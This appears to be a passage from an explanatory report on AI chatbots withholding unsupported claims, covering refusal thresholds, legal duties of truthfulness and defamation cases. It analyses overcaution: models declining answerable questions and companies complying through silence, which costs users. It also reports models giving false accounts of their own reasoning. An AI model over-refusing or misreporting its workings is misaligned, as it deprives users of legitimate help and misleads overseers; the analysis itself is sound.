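The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, refusing more than a fifth of the questions did not significantly lower people's overall opinion of the system, but the session took only about 17 minutes and nobody could switch to a rival. A better test would give real customers systems with different thresholds for withholding answers and count how many were still using them after several months. The result would probably vary by product. A law firm that has had to apologise to a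 judge for invented cases may pay for a system that withholds answers, even if a casual user would find it annoying.

### Who bears the cost

A single threshold affects some users much more than others. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on health questions in English and 60% of the time in Māori, and a filter withholds any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. If the filter can estimate that chance only from the question's language, it passes every answer in English and none in Māori. For every 100 questions asked in Māori, users avoid 40 wrong answers but lose 60 right ones.

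These numbers are invented, and direct measurements of this effect are scarce. OpenAI uses Māori as an example for a different purpose, to argue that a small model can identify its limits more easily than a large one. A small model with no ability in Māori can answer "I don't know", while a model with some ability has to estimate its confidence each time. The small model's answer is honest, but it doesn't give the user the information they asked for.

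There is better evidence that the loss to users varies with the type of question. In the tests of conformal filtering with a 95% target, the filter kept only about 4% to 5% of GPT-4o-mini's claims on two collections of questions, but a much larger share on a collection of trivia. Answers about rare subjects are likely to lose many claims too, because training data contains less about them and searches find fewer documents. Someone who takes a rare drug, for example, may also have fewer other places to ask.

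Removing the gate wouldn't make the system serve all users equally well. Kalai and colleagues' account predicts that models invent most about facts that appear rarely in the training text, so the users who get the fewest answers with a gate would get the most false ones without it. A lower threshold for Māori would give its speakers more answers but also more errors. Better sources and training data in Māori would allow more answers with fewer errors, but would cost more than lowering the threshold.

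How much users mind withheld answers also depends on temperament. Nahar and colleagues found that people with a stronger desire for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did, and were worse at telling true answers from false ones. If a company tried to please these users by no longer withholding unsupported claims, it would expose them to errors they are less able to notice.

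### Alternatives to silence

A system can do several things with a doubtful claim besides deleting it. For sentence (c), the user might read one of the following:

| Treatment | What the user reads |
| --- | --- |
| Give a reason | "I couldn't find out how often this happens." |
| Add a label | "This happens in 23% of people who take both drugs. [No source found]" |
| State a confidence | "I'm 40% confident that this happens in 23% of people who take both drugs." |
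| Make the claim vaguer | "This happens in some people who take both drugs." |
| Ask a question | "What dose of each drug do you take?" |

The experiment with 18 questions showed that giving a reason makes occasional refusals more acceptable, but the reason has to be true. Nahar and colleagues assigned the reasons in that experiment, and models that chose "Unknown" mostly gave a wrong reason. A gate can do better by reporting what it did, for example that it searched two leaflets and found no percentage.

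Labels leave the user to decide whether to believe a claim. In research that Nahar and colleagues review, highlighting doubtful passages made people more cautious, and warnings led them to rate false answers as less accurate. But an answer can influence people even when they recognise that it is probably wrong, so a user who sees the label may still remember the 23%.

A well-calibrated statement of confidence gives the user more information than a label. Jiang and colleagues object that other software can't easily use hedged statements. Users may also like them less, since people in Nahar and colleagues' study were more satisfied with answers that seemed more confident.

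A clarifying question helps when the answer depends on something the user knows. Under OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, asking for clarification is preferable to giving confident information that may be wrong. Nahar and colleagues leave clarifying questions and partial answers to future research. For sentence (d), about this week's blood pressure reading, it would help to ask how much ibuprofen the person plans to take and for how long. For (c), asking would only waste the user's time, because their own dose wouldn't reveal how many other people are affected.

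## Could a law or a company's own rules impose the requirement?

A company that makes its AI withhold unsupported claims risks losing users to competitors that don't. A law would reduce that risk by binding every company. It could require a result, such as output without false claims, or only a reasonable effort to achieve it. It could also require only that companies disclose how their models work and where they fail.

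### Penalising negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues would penalise "negligent suspected falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this at the time. The word "suspected" allows for the fact that a regulator often can't be certain either. Three factors decide whether a statement was negligent:

- what information the system had access to
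- how well AI systems of the time could understand the subject
- what standard of evidence applies in that field

The developer is responsible for the statement regardless of why the system made it, including when the system lacked information the developer should have given it.

An evaluator could compare the statement with what similar systems would write in the same situation. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. If nearly all other sales systems would describe the hats more accurately or admit ignorance, the claim was negligent. This test fails if every system in the trade has the same incentive to exaggerate.

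Their other test uses two scores for how likely the statement is to be true. Evaluators give the first, using everything known by the time they investigate. A group of benchmark AI systems gives the second. The statement is negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and invented scores, three statements might come out like this:

| Statement | Evaluators | Benchmark systems | Negligent? |
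| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The interaction affects 23% of people | 0.02 | 0.05 | Yes |
| The pharmacy closes at eight (a burst pipe had closed it early) | 0 | 0.95 | No |
| A guess that turns out to be right | 1 | 0.2 | No |

As the last row shows, the answers that were right by accident in Bronder's experiments would not count as negligent under this standard, although they would violate a rule against unjustified claims.

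Evans and colleagues judge statements rather than beliefs partly because outsiders can check statements. A developer could build a system so opaque that nobody can tell what it believes. A product may also consist of many connected systems, and the one that produces a statement may lack information that the others have, just as a company's spokeswoman may sincerely repeat something her colleagues know is false. Evans and colleagues also advise against making harm the test, because tracing the effects of each statement would be slow and expensive.

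To apply the standard, certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenge afterwards. A certifier needs full access to the system and a guarantee that the company will release the version that was tested. It also needs thousands of test questions to measure an error rate of one in 1,000. Adjudicators need records of the conversations. To save money, they could use software for a first check and convene experts only for difficult cases.

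Certification could be voluntary, with a label for systems that pass. An app store, an industry or a country could also make it compulsory.

### A duty on providers

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) are more concerned with "careless speech" than with obvious inventions. Careless speech consists of subtle errors, oversimplifications and biased answers in a confident tone. They argue that it gradually degrades shared knowledge, although no single answer may do measurable damage.

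One proposal would place a legal duty on companies that provide language models, whether for one purpose or for general use. Providers would have to take steps to align their models with "ground truth" and to draw on varied and representative sources. They would report on this to public institutions and civil society, and consult local people about contentious topics. The public would also take part in decisions about training and safeguards, so that companies alone didn't control them.

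Developers usually treat ground truth as the reference data they measure accuracy against. Wachter and colleagues object that when the data come from the internet, truth then depends on how often people have written something. Their own procedural account concerns how people investigate, debate and justify claims. It doesn't commit them to a single theory of truth or a single authoritative body of knowledge.

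The proposed duty therefore requires effort and disclosure but doesn't test individual claims. A provider could consult widely, publish its methods and use varied sources, and its model might still write that the interaction affects 23% of people. The duty's advantage over the negligence standard is that it also covers one-sided answers in which every sentence is true.

This duty would restrict how companies do business, but European courts accept such restrictions when they serve the public interest. For example, Wachter and colleagues mention a ruling that allowed a ban on marketing wine as "easily digestible".

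### Rules that already exist

None of the main existing rules requires a company to justify each claim before showing it to a user. The rules differ in whether they cover the invented 23% in sentence (c) of the ibuprofen answer.

| Rule | Type of demand | Does it cover the 23%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU data protection law | Result and reasonable effort | No, because the claim isn't about an identifiable person |
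| EU AI Act, for ordinary chatbots | Mainly disclosure | No |
| China's 2023 draft | Result | Yes |
| China's final 2023 rules | Effort | Only through general measures to improve accuracy |
| US federal procurement rule | Result in its wording, mostly disclosure in practice | Only if a federal agency bought the model |
| Defamation law | Usually reasonable care in the US, often proof of truth in Germany | No, because the claim harms nobody's reputation |

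Wachter and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act contains no general duty to produce true output. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, but this doesn't help people judge whether what the machine says is true. Systems for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, will have to reach an appropriate level of accuracy once the provisions covering them apply.

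The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Wachter and colleagues thought these might come to include misinformation. The code of practice published in 2025 lists four risks that developers must always consider, but ordinary factual errors are not among them. The four are mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

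China's internet regulator proposed the strictest requirement in its draft rules of April 2023, under which generated content had to be true and accurate. No language model could have met that standard. The final rules, in force since August 2023, instead require providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable.

In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requirement is close to a rule against unjustified claims. But the White House budget office's guidance of December 2025 relies mainly on contract terms and documents. Agencies must obtain a vendor's usage policy, a description of the model, and a way for users to report bad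 output. The guidance sets no maximum error rate and no test of whether a claim has support.

### Accurate data about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires companies to keep personal data accurate, to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors, and to be able to demonstrate that they comply. People can also ask a company for any available information about where it got data about them. Of these rules, this right comes closest to requiring justification for an individual claim, but it covers only information the company has and doesn't prohibit claims that have no source.

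OpenAI has had trouble meeting these requirements. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against it with Austria's data protection authority. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI admitted it could not correct false information in ChatGPT or identify where the data came from. According to Christakis in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR*, the case concerned a wrong date of birth for a public figure, presumably noyb's founder, Max Schrems. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that models will invent facts such as birthdays.

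A second complaint, in Norway, concerned a more damaging false claim. *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, from heise online, reports that ChatGPT said an innocent man had killed two of his children and tried to kill the third.

In 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities took the preliminary view that general warnings about errors help users interpret ChatGPT's output but don't satisfy the accuracy requirement.

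No court has settled the question. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists the grounds as having no legal basis for using the data, being insufficiently transparent, not reporting a data breach properly and not checking users' ages. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) also lists a violation of the accuracy principle.

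A court in Rome annulled the Italian data protection authority's whole decision against OpenAI in March 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations. It held that the authority had lost its power to act once OpenAI's Irish subsidiary was recognised as the company's European base. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis by legal scholars, finds this reasoning unpersuasive.

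When the court ruled, no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, as the Cross-Border Data Forum points out. Still, a temporary Italian ban in 2023 had led OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training, and age checks within weeks, though none of these changes made ChatGPT's claims more accurate.

### Defamation

Defamation law applies to false statements that damage someone's reputation. In the United States, a private person usually has to show that the publisher was at least negligent. Public figures have to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

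The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023, in a case that the law firm Haynes Boone says provided some of the first answers. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit that had nothing to do with him. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown that the company failed to take reasonable care. The court added that holding OpenAI liable just for releasing a model that makes mistakes would be liability without fault.

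Other plaintiffs may have stronger evidence of damage. PPC Land reports that customers of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, cancelled contracts after they read in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the firm. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and the two sides disputed whether a state or a federal court should hear the case.

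The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over its Bard chatbot's false accusations of sexual assault against him. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. She also let Starbuck pursue a theory that Google had deliberately biased the model against him. He said the chatbot had told him this, which is weak evidence because models can give false accounts of their own workings, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it had added two numbers.

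German courts have been stricter with Google. In 2013, the Federal Court of Justice considered a businessman's complaint that Google's autocomplete added "fraud" and "Scientology" to his name. The court reasoned that people expect the suggestions to have some connection with the name they type, even though Google bases them on other users' searches. Wachter and colleagues consider this case the most promising basis for a duty on language models. But the court didn't require Google to filter suggestions in advance. Google had to act only after someone told it about a violation, and then had to prevent similar ones.

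In 2026, a regional court in Munich issued a temporary injunction over the AI summaries that Google displays above its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to the Australian university UTS (2026). Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court rejected this argument because each summary was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable, Connor reports for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal.

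Legal scholar Natali Helberger, quoted by PPC Land, says the court also considered that Google controlled the technology and that an ordinary search for the companies' names produced nothing similar. The last point matters for any system that cites sources, because the summary had added a claim its sources did not make.

The Georgia and Munich courts treated warnings very differently. If American courts generally follow the Georgia decision, a company can reduce its risk by adding a disclaimer, which costs much less than checking claims.

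In England and Germany, a publisher that makes a damaging factual claim generally has to prove that it is true. English law called the defence of truth "justification" until 2013. The rule resembles one against unjustified claims, but it applies only when someone sues, and evidence the publisher finds after publication counts as much as evidence it already had.

Someone who was physically harmed by relying on a false claim about medicines would need a different kind of law. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product from December 2026, but it's unclear whether they cover a chatbot's advice. Under the older rules, the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

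### What developers ask of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave, and use it in training. Both documents discuss claims the model isn't sure of.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models to express uncertainty when this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". It ranks possible replies from best to worst:

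1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking places no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't specify how much worse the wrong answer is, so it sets no threshold for answering. It also ranks a lucky guess first if the model states it confidently.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning". Its reasoning should also be faithful, meaning that what it writes before an answer should reflect the real reasons for its behaviour. This standard depends on what Claude believes and why, so it has the problem that led Evans and colleagues to judge statements rather than beliefs.

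Neither document requires a source or an argument for each claim. A company can also change its document whenever it likes, and a user who reads a false claim usually can't enforce the document. Consumer law might give the documents some legal force, because a company that advertises a standard and knowingly ignores it may be deceiving its customers.

### Who decides what counts as support?

Any legal standard gives somebody the power to decide which claims are acceptable. Evans and colleagues compare the worst outcome to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government might appoint sympathetic adjudicators, whose early rulings would become precedents. If later adjudicators relied on AI systems approved under those rulings, errors in the early rulings could last for decades.

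Existing rules give some grounds for this worry. China's rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and to become more accurate. The American executive order requires truthfulness and bans favouring "ideological dogmas", giving diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Both governments want accurate output but also have a political interest in what models write.

Even honest officials can be wrong, as the World Health Organization was about how COVID-19 spreads. Powerful interests can also resist true claims. Evans and colleagues suggest that "Smoking causes cancer" might have been such a claim in the 1950s.

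Their main reply is that models should be allowed to make almost any claim with suitable caveats. A model could even write that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Rulings should rest on evidence rather than precedent, so that adjudicators can correct their mistakes. One group would find it harder to control several independent bodies than a single one, although each extra body is another that someone might capture.

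The caveats would protect dissent but weaken the rule by permitting statements such as "I believe the interaction affects 23% of people, though I have no source." A rule against unjustified claims would have to prohibit this sentence, so it would need more trustworthy adjudicators than the rule Evans and colleagues propose.

A compulsory gate would block millions of claims without a hearing, and users would never learn what it had removed. Defenders of regulation can point out that courts already decide what is true in fraud and defamation cases, but courts consider one dispute at a time, hear both sides and allow appeals.

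A process duty, like the one Wachter and colleagues propose, avoids much of this problem. The regulator would check whether a company had tested its model, chosen its sources carefully and corrected known errors, but would not rule on individual claims. But a company can follow every procedure and still produce a poor model. The regulator would also have some indirect influence over content, since it would decide what counts as a careful choice of sources.

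Another option is to limit the rule to fields where errors do serious harm and competent authorities already exist. Medicines are a good example because regulators approve the leaflets that come with them. Evans and colleagues note that many benefits of truthful AI don't depend on controversial subjects. But people ask general chatbots about everything, so a chatbot would have to detect when a question about a sore back had become a question about drug interactions.

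In the United States, a broad rule would probably also face a constitutional challenge. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and declined to treat all false statements as unprotected speech. Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech. The procurement rule is less exposed to this challenge because the government is choosing what to buy rather than regulating what others may publish.

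### When silence is the cheapest way to comply

A company can obey any rule against unsupported claims by having its model answer fewer questions. How far a company would go depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a right answer earns the company v, a false one leads to a fine F, and regulators detect a share d of false answers. If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering is profitable only when

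$$p > \frac{dF}{dF+v}$$

If the fine is €10,000 and regulators detect one false answer in 10,000, the average penalty for a false answer is €1. If a right answer is worth one cent, answering is then worthwhile only when the chatbot is at least about 99% confident. If regulators detect only one false answer in a million, that threshold falls to 50%. The same law could therefore make a chatbot decline most questions or leave it free to guess, depending on how many false answers regulators detect.

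A regulator can discourage needless silence by measuring how many questions a system answers as well as how many it gets wrong. A health service that buys a chatbot could require it to answer, say, 80% of a set of common questions about medicines and get at most 1% of those answers wrong. This works only if good evidence exists for at least 80% of the questions. Otherwise, the model would have to guess to reach the minimum.

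The regulator also needs independent measurements, because a company that writes its own test can choose questions that its model handles well. Evans and colleagues suggest having organisations test released systems for falsehoods, much as consumer groups test products. Full Fact did this on a small scale by asking chatbots questions daily. An auditor should keep some questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

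Audits cost money, and Evans and colleagues warn that rules that are expensive to follow but easy to evade hurt honest companies most. They mention a system in which the government sets the standard and licenses private regulators, who compete to enforce it efficiently. That competition could also lower standards if companies can choose the most lenient regulator.

An audit could test justification directly if companies had to keep records of why their systems allowed each claim. The auditor would pick claims at random and ask for the support that the system had when it made them. The company could produce the leaflet to support (b), that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril, but it would have nothing to show for (c). That claim would fail even if a later trial found that the figure was 23%.
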